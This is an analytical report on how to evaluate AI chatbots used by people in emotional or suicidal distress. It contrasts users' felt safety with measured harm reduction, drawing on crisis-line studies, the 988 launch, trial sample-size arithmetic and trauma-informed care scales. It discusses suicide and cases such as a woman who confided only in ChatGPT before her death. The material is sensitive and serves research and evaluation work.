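# Felt safety and measured harm reduction in AI conversations with distressed users

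## Why feeling safe and being safer are different questions

Many people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for emotional support, sometimes when they are in severe distress, and they often describe the chatbot as a safe place to talk. Developers, regulators and health services run safety evaluations to test whether a product harms its users. The value of users' reports of feeling safe as evidence in these evaluations depends on whether the people who felt safe also fared better afterwards, which has to be measured separately.

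In an invented case, a man opens a chatbot at one in the morning after a row with his brother. He writes that he is tired of everything and has not told his wife. The chatbot replies patiently and asks him directly whether he is thinking of ending his life. He writes that he isn't, or not tonight. A helpline number appears, and the conversation continues for another forty minutes, mostly about his brother. In a survey shown when he closes the window, he rates how safe he felt as five on a scale of one to five.

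The rating of five suggests that he probably did not feel judged or pushed, and he may well come back. But it is equally consistent with two very different outcomes. Having found the words once, he may say them again to his wife at breakfast. Or he may feel no need to tell her because he has told the chatbot, and when the thoughts return on Saturday, nobody near him will know. Nobody can tell from the rating whether "not tonight" was true, or what he would have done at one in the morning without the chatbot.

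### The terms

A distressed user is someone whose distress strains or exceeds their ability to cope, with or without suicidal thoughts. The definition covers both cases because suicidal thoughts are often not what starts the conversation. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. About 40% described a painful event in a relationship as the trigger, and only four people said they had been actively suicidal at the time.

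Felt safety is a user's own sense, during or after a conversation, of being free from threat, judgement and coercion. The user is the authority on it, so a clinician reading the transcript cannot overrule a user who says he felt safe. Felt safety is narrower than satisfaction, which surveys ask about more often. In the same study, 42 of the 53 respondents (79.2%) were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the episode they described. Some of them may have been satisfied with useful advice but felt quite exposed while getting it.

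Harm reduction here means fewer or less severe harms than would have occurred otherwise. (In drug policy, the phrase means limiting the damage from drug use without requiring people to stop.) For a conversation with an AI, it is the difference between the harm that follows if a person has the conversation and the harm that follows if the same person does not. This is hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. Comparing someone's state at the time of the conversation with their state a few days later doesn't solve the problem, since people tend to reach out when they feel worst and many would feel somewhat better a few days later without any help. An evaluator also has to specify the alternative, because a chatbot might do better than no conversation at all and worse than a call to a friend.

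A proximal outcome is a change that an evaluator measures during a conversation or at its end, such as a fall in agitation between the first message and the last. A distal outcome is what happens in the following days, months or years, such as renewed suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt or entry into treatment. Researchers draw the line in different places. Ajmani and colleagues use "proximal outcome" for whatever the person did after the conversation, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) extends the term to sleep that night and later behaviour. Limiting the term to the conversation itself is practical because it then covers everything an evaluator can learn without contacting the user again.

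Evaluators use surrogate measures (also known as proxy measures) because they are convenient. A surrogate measure is an early measure that evaluators use in place of a later outcome because they think it predicts the effect on that outcome. Drug trials, for example, use blood pressure in place of strokes. Felt safety can have two roles in an evaluation. It can count for its own sake, since feeling threatened or coerced while in distress is bad whatever happens next. It can also serve as a surrogate for harm reduction, in which case evaluators need to test whether it predicts that outcome.

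### Four combinations

The table shows four cases, based on whether the user feels safe and whether they end up better or worse off than they would have been otherwise. The examples are invented.

| | Better off afterwards | Worse off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt safe** | A student calms down, sleeps, and tells her sister the next day. | A man feels so well understood that he cancels his therapy appointment, and his symptoms deepen. |
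| **Felt unsafe** | A woman finds a direct question about suicide intrusive and logs off annoyed, but rings the helpline an hour later. | A teenager gets a stock refusal, feels dismissed, and tells nobody else. |

A satisfaction survey could replace an outcome study, and would cost much less, if nearly everyone fell into the top left and bottom right cells. In the other two cells, ratings are misleading in opposite directions. A developer who relies on them will overlook the man who cancelled his appointment, because he gave a five, and may remove the question that led the woman to the helpline, because she gave a two.

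Knowing how many users felt safe and how many ended up better off doesn't tell an evaluator how many felt safe but ended up worse off. Suppose that of 100 users, 80 felt safe and 70 ended up better off, while the other 30 ended up worse off. The number who felt safe but ended up worse off could be anything from 10 to 30. If it is 10, all 20 users who felt unsafe ended up worse off, so a poor rating always matched a bad outcome, although the ratings missed 10 other bad outcomes. If it is 30, all 20 users who felt unsafe ended up better off, so a poor rating always matched a good outcome. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs both measures on the same people, not a survey of one group and an outcome study of another.

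Elements of the top right cell have occurred in real cases. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her story shows that a person can tell a chatbot what she hides from everyone able to step in. It can't establish whether, without the chatbot, she would have told her therapist or nobody at all. Morrin, a psychiatric researcher at King's College London, describes less visible routes to the same cell. A user can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows to the chatbot, even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe.

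In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had used an AI chatbot for emotional support. Their most common reason for using one was not wanting to burden other people. Respondents across the sample reported benefits, but those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported relying on the AI more, and seeing more behaviour from it that made harm easier, than those who had not. A single score averaged over all users would have hidden that the group with the most at stake reported both help and harm.

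### How many people this concerns

The usual figures on scale come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The post gives only percentages, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied them to the more than 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. It got 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added to get a total.

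These estimates measure something rare, so small detection errors can distort them. OpenAI notes that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the relevant conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 1,000 discloses a suicidal plan, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of everybody else. The company would then report a share of about 0.19%, nearly double the true 0.1%, and slightly more than half the flagged users would be false alarms. Undercounting is also a problem, because the 0.15% covers explicit indicators and leaves out people who hint or say nothing. The figure is also weekly, so the number of different people over a year must be at least as large, though how much larger depends on how many of them return.

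The user base has grown since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put it at more than 900 million a week, and by the end of 2026 the company's figure was 1.2 billion. If the 0.15% share still held, that would be 1.8 million people a week, but this estimate is weak. The February update gave no new share, and Varadarajan and colleagues were still using 0.15% in November 2026, after a year in which the models, the safeguards and the users had all changed. The user count is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. The October 2025 figure of about 1.2 million people a week remains better founded, since its share and user base date from the same month.

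Even if the figure of 1.2 million people is only a rough order of magnitude, it matters for anyone designing an evaluation. If a change to a chatbot alters what happens after the conversation for one in 1,000 of those people, it affects 1,200 of them in a week. A study with a few hundred participants would very likely miss an effect of that size.

### Three kinds of evidence

An evaluator may hold evidence of what users say, of how replies score, or of what happens later.

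Only ratings, surveys and interviews measure felt safety directly, but they are limited by who answers and what those people remember. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US charity, and asked people to recall their most memorable instance of turning to AI in a crisis. They did not ask for chat transcripts, so they knew what the chatbot did only from respondents' memories. The 79.2% figure excludes anyone who had died or was too unwell to complete the survey, which took about 45 minutes.

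Evaluators can instead use a response audit, which tests a chatbot's replies against a clinical standard without tracking what happens to users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked one such audit, VERA-MH, in which one AI model plays a user at some level of suicide risk, a chatbot responds, and another model grades the conversation. Clinicians graded the same 90 simulated conversations on points such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user towards human care. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the automated grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. These results are good evidence that trained people can recognise a sound reply and that a machine can apply their standard. They provide no evidence about harm because the users were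 simulated, and the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic those users were.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its standard in conversations about suicide and self-harm had dropped by an estimated 65%. This figure counts replies, and nobody has measured how they relate to suicide attempts or hospital admissions, so it does not establish a 65% reduction in harm. More generally, Varadarajan and colleagues state that none of the clinically grounded evaluations of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk real users.

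Evidence of what happens after a conversation comes from follow-up interviews, trials and health records. Morrin argues that this evidence is needed because two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say least. Morrin therefore wants clinicians to report suspected chatbot-related episodes, and consenting patients to donate transcripts that researchers can link to admissions, medication changes and self-harm. This work is slow and raises obvious privacy problems, and without a comparison group researchers cannot tell from even a perfect record what would have happened otherwise. Trials do have a comparison group, but those that report reduced symptoms have mostly tested specialised chatbots on people with mild to moderate problems. Varadarajan and colleagues note that these trials also tend to exclude anyone in acute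 danger.

Companies have reason to favour scores of a model's replies, because they can test the model before release and retrain it if it does badly. Clinicians may care more about later outcomes, because they are responsible for patients long after a conversation ends. Users may trust their own experience, because they were in the conversation and decide whether to open up again.

*OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI defended its product for teenagers in October 2026 with data on use. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and nearly half paused or stopped within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. The same day, the campaigning group Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 test prompts. Its testers had explicitly discussed suicidal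 thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably finished before the parental controls became active. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The dispute was about time spent and missing alerts, and neither side had data on how any teenager was doing a month later.

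## Choosing which harms to count and when

An evaluator who wants to know how users fare after a conversation has to decide what to measure and how long to wait. Crisis lines, which offer free and usually anonymous support by phone, chat or text, have faced the same choice for decades. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018. About half measured only changes by the end of the contact, and the rest followed up between one week and four years later. Unlike a chatbot, a crisis line has a trained person answering, but in both cases the service seldom learns what happens to a distressed stranger after the conversation.

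### A ladder of outcomes

Researchers have measured outcomes ranging from common ones that can be measured quickly to the most important ones, which are rare, slow to appear and hard to trace to one conversation.

| Outcome | Who can observe it | How soon | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress during the conversation | The user, the counsellor or a listening observer | Minutes | People make contact when they feel worst, so some would calm down anyway |
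| Suicidal intent at its end | The same people, if somebody asks | Minutes | Users may hide it, and counsellors may not ask |
| Suicidal thoughts weeks later | Only the user | One week to a few months | Many users don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest |
| Entry into treatment | The user, or a health service with records | Days to months | It depends on cost and availability, and records miss care elsewhere |
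| Suicide attempts | The user, relatives or hospitals | Months | Relatives may not know, and hospitals see only some attempts |
| Deaths | Coroners and death registries | A year or more | Numbers are small, and people at high risk are likelier to use the service |

Improvement on one outcome doesn't guarantee improvement on another. A caller can hang up calmer but with the same suicidal intent, and someone in treatment may still have suicidal thoughts but stop acting on them. Evaluators should therefore name their main outcome before they see any data. If they tested all six outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the service affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%, assuming the tests were independent.

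### Listening in on calls

Silent monitoring, in which trained observers listen to crisis calls without taking part and rate them, covers the bottom two rungs. Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, in *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, describe a version they used at ten Californian call centres. The monitor records the caller's problems, whether the counsellor asks about suicide, how the counsellor behaves, and how distressed the caller sounds at the start and end of the call. If a call ends with the caller still in imminent danger, the monitor can alert a supervisor. The ratings exclude callers under 18, callers who don't speak English and counsellors who declined to take part. Across 241 calls, distress fell in 43% on average, ranging from 28% at one centre to 64% at another.

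King and colleagues (2003) instead used recordings of 100 calls made in 1998 and 1999 to Kids HelpLine, an Australian service for young people. Two independent raters compared the first five minutes in which suicidal thoughts became evident with the last five minutes of the call. Hoffberg and colleagues report that by the end, suicidal thoughts had eased, callers' mental state had improved and fewer callers were at imminent risk, though 14% were still suicidal. The study's design favours finding improvement, because the first excerpt begins when the caller is talking about suicide, which may be the worst point of the call. The 14% figure is more reliable than the reported improvement, since this bias would tend to lower it.

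In the best-known monitoring study, by Mishara and colleagues, observers listened to 1,431 crisis calls to 14 US centres in 2003 and 2004. Many of their ratings showed no significant change during the call, but when callers did change, they mostly improved. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that 48.7% of callers were less helpless by the end and 40% were more hopeful.

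The observers also recorded that counsellors did not ask 723 of the callers (50.5%) about suicidal thoughts. In 159 calls the counsellor knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a means, yet counsellors asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was under way. By the researchers' minimum standards, 15.6% of calls were unacceptable, for reasons such as a lack of empathy or respect, and in four of these the counsellor encouraged the caller to go ahead with suicide. In two calls the research team started an emergency rescue because the counsellor had failed to. A caller whom nobody asked about suicide may still have hung up in a better mood, so an evaluator who measured only mood would have missed the most common failing.

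Calls went better when the helper was supportive and respectful. The warmth may have helped, but it is also easier to be warm to a caller who is already calming down.

Monitors can rate only what they hear, so they can miss suicidal thoughts that callers don't mention. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), Kalafat and colleagues followed up 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as distressed but not suicidal. Fifty-two of them said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of those said they had told the crisis worker.

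Averages can also hide how few callers change. Mishara and colleagues later monitored 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec and rated suicidal urgency on a seven-point scale, from thoughts without a plan to a decision to act within 24 hours. The drop in average urgency was statistically significant, but urgency stayed the same in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 7.8%. Anyone scoring chatbot conversations this way should report all three percentages.

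### A randomised test of counsellor training

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the call itself contributed to any change during it. Gould, Cross and their colleagues came closer to an answer in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, which tested the ASIST training course. Centres in the US national hotline network received the training in a randomised order, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centres in 2008 and 2009.

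Callers were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end if their counsellor had taken the course, with an odds ratio of 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). If 40 in 100 callers seemed less suicidal after talking to a counsellor who hadn't taken the course, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.74 gives odds of 1.16, or about 54 in 100 callers, which is an increase of about a third rather than 74%. The effects on hope, depression and feeling overwhelmed were smaller, with odds ratios between 1.31 and 1.46.

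Trained counsellors explored callers' reasons for living more often, but according to *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, they were no more likely to establish rapport, show empathy or ask about suicide plans and past attempts. The gain therefore probably didn't come from greater warmth, and monitors may have judged some callers to be less suicidal without hearing them answer a direct question. The trial compared two kinds of call and followed callers only until they hung up, so it can't establish whether calling was better than not calling, or whether anybody was safer a week later.

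### After the conversation

To measure later outcomes, researchers have to contact people again. Only 49.5% of the 1,617 callers in Kalafat and colleagues' study took part in the follow-up, and those who did had been more overwhelmed during the call than those who did not.

Medical records avoid that problem for entry into treatment. Britton and colleagues matched 13,444 callers whom the US Veterans Crisis Line had referred for care with the records of the veterans' health service. Within seven days, 91% of those who had used the service before came in person, compared with 71% of those who had not. Gould and colleagues interviewed callers to the national hotline about two weeks after a referral and found that 41.9% had followed it up. Much of the gap may come from differences in access to care. Veterans had a health service open to them, while among the national callers, 59.6% of those with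 insurance used mental health care, compared with 35.6% of those without. Counting entry into treatment partly measures how easy treatment is to get, so evaluators should compare users who have similar access.

Few studies have measured suicide attempts. Mishara and colleagues (2005) followed up with people who had called about a suicidal male family member or friend, asking two and six months later how he was doing. The callers reported fewer attempts than before, but they could report only attempts they knew about. Hoffberg and colleagues also found errors in the published results and poorly explained dropout.

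To count deaths, Chan and colleagues matched users of a Hong Kong helpline for older people with coroners' records. The suicide rate was 86.3 per 100,000 among men who used the helpline and 42.8 among women, about 2.6 times the rates for older people in general. People at higher risk are more likely to need a helpline, so the higher rates are not evidence that it did harm. The same problem would affect any comparison between people who confide in a chatbot and people who do not. The Hong Kong study was still the only one of the 33 that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias.

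The reviewers rated 80% of the studies at high risk and concluded that high-quality evidence for crisis lines was lacking. Many of the studies had excluded the callers in greatest danger. The reviewers counted two randomised trials, the test of counsellor training and the 2005 study of relatives and friends. There may be only one, since Jaycox and colleagues state that participants in the 2005 study were not randomly assigned.

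*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), a later review, is more favourable. It covered 24 studies, 16 of them on phone or text support, and describes the evidence for crisis lines as robust. Suicidal thoughts or distress fell in study after study. The exception was a moderated peer-support forum, after which 35% of those surveyed felt better and 12% felt worse. But the review did not formally rate the quality of the studies, and it found no good evidence on medium- or long-term effects. The agreement between studies is also less reassuring because most of them compare people before and after with no control group, and so share the same bias. In one trial in the review, Frey and colleagues sent some of 421 men to a website about depression and suicide. Suicidal thoughts fell by about as much in the men who were not sent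 there, so the website would have looked effective if the trial had had no control group.

The newer review therefore adds to the evidence for short-term relief but doesn't overturn the verdict of 2020 on lasting benefit.

### Deaths after the launch of 988

In July 2022 the United States replaced its ten-digit crisis number with 988, and it spent more than $1.5 billion expanding the service. In a research letter published in JAMA in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena examined suicides among young people after the change. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the method and results. The researchers fitted a statistical model to deaths from January 1999 onwards, extended its trend and seasonal pattern past the launch, and compared this projection with actual deaths. Between the launch and the end of 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide,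 which was 4,372 (11.0%) fewer than the projected 39,901 (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

Several checks support a link with 988. The ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146.2%) had 18.2% fewer deaths than projected, compared with 10.6% in the ten states where calls rose least (by 23.6%). Deaths among people over 65, who use the line less, fell by only 4.5%. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect, did not change significantly. There was also no similar fall in young people's suicides in England, which launched no such line.

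None of this settles the cause, because the 4,372 is the gap between a real count and a projection. If the long rise in young people's suicides was about to level off anyway, the projection was too high, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that possibility. The choice of age group matters too. In Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), Patel said that the effect looked slight across all ages and that the larger fall appeared when the team broke the data down. Looking at younger people was reasonable because they use 988 more, but the most striking result among several groups is often partly due to chance.

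The comparison between states is also weaker than it first appears. Calls grew about six times as fast in the first group as in the second, yet the fall in deaths was less than twice as large. A straight line through the two results implies a fall of about 9% in a state where calls did not grow. That estimate is crude because it rests on only two points, and 988 could have helped through texts, publicity or faster answers. Still, the simplest explanation is that much of the fall had other causes. The researchers mention greater awareness of mental health, wider access to care and economic change.

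The 988 Lifeline's limited reach is another reason for caution. Wise (2026) reports in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it. If the same were true of the young people who would otherwise have died, conversations would have had to prevent more than half of the deaths among those who used the line to cut total deaths by 11%.

According to more recent data in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), suicide deaths at all ages peaked in 2022, fell through 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while contacts with 988 kept growing. The 2025 count is provisional, and the rise is small compared with the about 14,000 suicides a year among people aged 15 to 34 alone. These data cover a different period and a wider age range than the JAMA result, so they don't contradict it. But they show that deaths can rise while use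 of the line grows, which makes it risky to credit or blame the line for changes in a national total.

### How many people a trial needs

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but for rare outcomes it has to be enormous. Suppose an evaluator assigns people at random to one of two versions of a service and wants to detect a 20% reduction in some harm. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With a two-sided 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

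n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who have the outcome in the comparison arm, and p₂ is the share in the other arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 40% of the comparison arm have the outcome, a 20% reduction lowers p₂ to 32%. The square bracket comes to 0.4576 and the squared difference to 0.0064, so n is 7.84 × 0.4576 ÷ 0.0064, or about 560.

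| Share with the outcome (comparison arm) | Share after a 20% reduction | People per arm | Expected cases in the comparison arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 560 | 224 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 | 346 |
| 0.05% | 0.04% | 705,000 | 353 |

For a rare outcome, the trial needs about 350 cases in the comparison arm (last column), so the required sample grows as the outcome becomes rarer. With 1,000 people per arm and a 2% rate in the comparison arm, the evaluator would expect 20 cases there and 16 in the other arm, and chance alone often produces a gap of four.

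The rates are illustrative, but the lowest, 0.05%, is plausible for deaths. It equals 50 per 100,000, which is between the rates for women and men who used the Hong Kong helpline. At that rate, the two arms together would need 1.41 million people, more than the estimated 1.2 million who showed signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT in a week in October 2025.

Real trials need more people than the formula gives. If only 49.5% answer at follow-up, as in Kalafat and colleagues' study, the evaluator must enrol about 1,130 per arm to end up with 560, and enrolling more people does not make those who answer more typical. The formula also assumes that people's outcomes are independent. Callers to the same centre tend to resemble one another, so randomising whole call centres can double or triple the number needed. A chatbot company can avoid this increase by randomising individual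 users.

In the recent large trials covered by *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, young people found the suicide prevention programmes acceptable, but no trial showed an effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts. Suicidal thoughts are fairly common in such groups, so a trial of ordinary size can provide real evidence against a large benefit. The same trial may have had little chance of detecting a real reduction in attempts, which are rarer.

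### Harms that suicide measures miss

*Loneliness and emotional support helpline use in Spain* covers 20 years of calls, and suicide was the main reason for only a small share of them. If chatbot users are similar, counting suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths would miss most of the harm a chatbot could do.

Jaycox and colleagues summarise a study by Litman (1976) in which a crisis centre phoned one group of people every week for an average of 18 months and compared them with a control group. The two groups did not differ in deaths by suicide, but the people who received calls were less depressed and less likely to live alone, had better relationships, and made better use of professional help. A chatbot could make these same outcomes worse, and an evaluator who tracked only deaths would miss the harm. Because such outcomes are common, a trial with several hundred people in each arm may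 be enough to detect changes in them.

Dependence is hard to measure from usage alone. Samaritans, a British helpline, offers one-off support, yet *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* notes that many people call it repeatedly. Some repeat callers may be managing a long illness sensibly, while others may be using the calls to avoid everything else in their lives. To tell these groups apart, an evaluator can ask whether users have tried and failed to cut down, and whether the conversations interfere with their sleep or work.

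To measure isolation, the evaluator can ask users how many people they confided in during the past week, once at the start and again some weeks later. A control group is essential because people with nobody to talk to are more likely to turn to a chatbot in the first place.

To measure delayed care, an evaluator can count the days from a user's first mention of a serious problem to their first appointment. The evaluator must include users who never get an appointment, since leaving them out would remove the longest delays. Recording only whether someone entered treatment within six months is not enough, because a man who sees a doctor in the fifth month would count as a success even if he would have gone in the first week without the chatbot.

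## Measuring whether users feel safe

Finding out whether a chatbot delayed someone's care takes months. An evaluator can find out the same night whether the user felt safe, but only by asking, and the answer depends heavily on the question. Many health and social services approach felt safety through trauma-informed practice, which means they assume any user may have lived through trauma and try not to repeat the experience.

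### Safety as users define it

The standard account of trauma comes from guidance published in 2014 by SAMHSA, the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. SAMHSA describes trauma as an event or set of circumstances that a person experiences as harmful or life-threatening and that has lasting adverse effects. The definition depends partly on the person's own experience, so if social workers remove two siblings from an abusive home, the removal may be traumatic for one but not the other.

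Services can unintentionally repeat a trauma. In one of SAMHSA's examples, staff place a neglected and abandoned child in a seclusion room. They may intend to calm the child, but the child may feel abandoned again. Staff can't tell from their own intentions whether a practice feels threatening, so SAMHSA gives high priority to understanding safety "as defined by those served". In a chat, a direct question about suicide may relieve one user and alarm another who once answered such a question honestly and ended up on a locked ward.

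SAMHSA wrote its six general principles for organisations with staff and buildings, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation for chatbots.

| Principle | What SAMHSA asks of a service | What it could mean in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | People feel physically and psychologically safe, and the setting is safe | The user can decline a question without getting a lecture |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | The service makes decisions openly | Before the user confides anything, the chatbot explains that it is software, who can read the chat and when it would alert someone |
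| Peer support | People who have lived through trauma help one another | The chatbot points to a survivors' group and doesn't pretend to have a past of its own |
| Collaboration and mutuality | Staff share power and decisions with clients | The chatbot asks whether the user wants advice or just wants to talk |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | Staff build on clients' strengths and support their choices | The user gets several options for help and can stop or delete the chat at any time |
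| Cultural, historical and gender issues | The service moves past stereotypes and recognises historical trauma | The chatbot doesn't assume that everyone can safely call the police |

SAMHSA also advises staff to expect trauma in anyone they serve, so a chatbot that follows the guidance doesn't need to ask users about their past. The safety principle requires that the setting be safe as well as feel safe. A woman may feel safe confiding in a chatbot on her phone but still be in danger because her violent partner reads it every evening.

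### Effects on patients

Few good trials have tested whether services that follow these principles help patients more than other services do, and reviewers disagree about what the existing studies show.

Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler (2025), in *Trauma-Informed Care*, summarise a systematic review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The review covered 12 studies in settings that included primary care, psychiatric hospitals and child welfare services. Most of the programmes trained staff, in anything from one two-hour session to several sessions over a year. All 12 studies had a high risk of bias, and the reviewers could not reach a conclusion about any outcome.

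*Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* (2025) is far more favourable. It pooled 13 randomised trials and found an average effect of 1.03 standard deviations in programmes aimed at the people receiving a service. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant did better than about 85% of the comparison group, which would be an unusually large effect for a change in how staff run a service. This may be partly because the outcomes included knowledge, skills and awareness about trauma, which a course can raise without easing anyone's symptoms. Programmes also tended to work better when they had a medical care component, so some of the benefit may have come from treatment.

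Evidence from schools is also thin. Maynard, Farina and colleagues (2019) searched for experiments and quasi-experiments for their review, *Effects of trauma-informed approaches in schools*, and found none that qualified. *Multi-Tiered Trauma-Informed School Programs to Improve Mental Health Among Youth*, from the US Community Preventive Services Task Force (CPSTF), reports that symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell by a median of 34.8% across five studies. The task force considered this reduction meaningful but rated the evidence insufficient because the studies had weak designs.

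The most promising results may come from psychiatric and residential units for young people. *What are effective strategies for implementing trauma-informed care* concludes that thorough programmes may reduce seclusion, restraint and injuries. A later review, *Trauma Informed Interventions to Reduce Seclusion, Restraint and Restrictive Practices*, warns that the lack of randomisation makes it hard to tell what caused the improvements. The findings on seclusion and restraint don't carry over to chatbots, which can't do either.

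Bristol Health Partners' *Evidence for trauma-informed organisational change programmes* reports that no study of these programmes in primary care or community mental health care measured adverse events or harm. If staff became so careful not to upset patients that they stopped asking about suicide, these studies would not have detected it. The six principles are still a sensible source of questions for users, but a service can't cite favourable answers as evidence that it reduces harm.

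### Feelings and judgements that resemble felt safety

Questionnaires often measure satisfaction, trust, relief or the working alliance instead of felt safety. People who score high on one often score high on the others, but the measures are not interchangeable.

A man may be very satisfied with the letter a chatbot helped him write to his estranged son, even though he felt mocked while they drafted it.

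Trust concerns what the chatbot will do for the user. A student may feel safe telling a chatbot about a break-up because it won't laugh or gossip, but still believe none of its advice.

Relief is a fall in distress, and a user can feel safe without it. A widow who describes her husband's death for the first time, for example, may feel entirely safe and still finish the conversation in tears.

Felt safety differs from the working alliance, which is the agreement between a client and a therapist on goals and tasks, together with the bond between them. A woman who opens a chatbot once to complain about her boss may feel safe without having any goal to agree on. Someone else may quite like a chatbot and have agreed with it to cut down on drinking, but dread its daily check-ins.

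### How chatbot studies have measured safety

*Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (Kollig, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 publications on 28 mental health chatbots. None cited SAMHSA's trauma-informed care framework, though 26 named at least one of its principles: trust or transparency in 18 publications, collaboration in 11, safety in eight, empowerment in three, cultural or gender issues in two and peer support in one. Most did not define the terms.

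Four of the eight publications on safety treated it as something users feel. One linked this feeling to the chatbot not triggering painful reactions, another to whether the chatbot seemed to know right from wrong, and the others to a good working alliance or true anonymity. The remaining four linked safety to features such as detecting suicidal thoughts. According to the publications, half of the 28 chatbots had a crisis feature, but researchers had rarely tested whether these features worked.

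Only one of the four studies of felt safety, by Wester and colleagues, measured it with an established scale. They asked whether users felt calm, anxious or neutral during the interaction, using part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which roboticists developed to record people's impressions of robots. This may work well for people who arrive calm, but a distressed user may arrive anxious, and a low score would then count against a chatbot that didn't cause the anxiety. An evaluator could also ask the question at the start, but the change in score would measure relief rather than felt safety.

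Many more of the studies used versions of the Working Alliance Inventory, which comes from psychotherapy. Its items cover agreement on goals, collaboration on tasks, mutual respect and the emotional bond. The inventory has a long record with human therapists, but that doesn't validate it for software. Clients can judge whether a therapist respects them, but users who answer the same item about a chatbot may be rating its politeness or may be confused by the question.

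General usability scales are even less suitable. The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire includes an item on whether responses were "useful, appropriate, and informative", so a user who found them informative but inappropriate has no good way to answer.

The people and products in these studies also differ from those most relevant to this report. Twenty-nine of the 38 publications covered only people recruited outside clinical settings, and only one focused on patients with trauma. The search ended in August 2024, and only one of the 28 chatbots relied entirely on generative AI. Most followed rules or scripts, so their users were unlikely to get the unscripted replies that a system like ChatGPT produces.

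### A scale built from users' answers

Lu, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma-informed conversational agents for mental health*, developed a scale specifically for chatbots. They surveyed 606 adults who reported a history of mental health concerns and had used a mental health chatbot. They looked for groups of items that people tended to answer alike, and kept 18 items in five groups.

| Group | Sample item, paraphrased |
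|---|---|
| Trust and transparency | The chatbot responds to my experiences in the way I expect |
| Data safety | The chatbot respects my privacy |
| Empowerment | The chatbot helps me believe I can change things in my life |
| Peer support | The chatbot offers ways to connect with other people |
| Cultural sensitivity | The chatbot avoids words that may trigger me |

The items within each group were consistent with one another, with reliability between 0.77 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The five groups also fitted the data closely, but Lu and colleagues tested the fit on the same 606 people whose answers had suggested the groups, so the scale still needs testing on a new sample. Consistent items have something in common, but it may not be felt safety. To check, researchers would have to compare the scores with an independent sign of felt safety, such as what users tell an interviewer.

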